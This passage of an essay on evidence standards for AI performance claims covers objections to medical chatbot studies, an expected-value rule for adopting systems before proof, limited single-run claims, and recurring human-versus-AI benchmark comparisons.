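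John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments. He also cited a study in which most patients had trouble getting the help they needed from chatbots (Landymore, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, 2026). If Whyte is right, a hasty change would harm patients.

Part of the answer is that believing a claim and acting on it are separate decisions. Suppose that a system is better than current practice with probability p, that it would then bring each patient a benefit G, and that it would otherwise cause a harm L. Using it straight away is the better bet when

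pG > (1 − p)L.

With p = 0.8, this holds if the possible harm is twice the possible benefit but not if it is five times as large. A hospital can therefore reasonably adopt a system before anyone has shown that it beats doctors, if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It can also introduce the system for a random half of its patients, so that many of them benefit early and the hospital learns whether it works.

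Under this standard, a team that can't afford an outcome study can still publish a metric claim as soon as it has the scores, and it can release its outputs so that others can run the more expensive tests. Chen and colleagues similarly allow developers who can't afford to repeat a whole training process to report a single run, if they limit the claim to that run.

Tests that run on a regular schedule reduce the delay further. Metaculus and First Proof Project have repeated their comparisons between humans and AI with newer systems, using new questions each time. The organizers have already recruited people and settled the rules, so developers of a new system can get an independent result within weeks or months. Medicine, law and scientific research have few such tests, and creating them would speed up the recognition of real advances more than accepting weaker evidence would.
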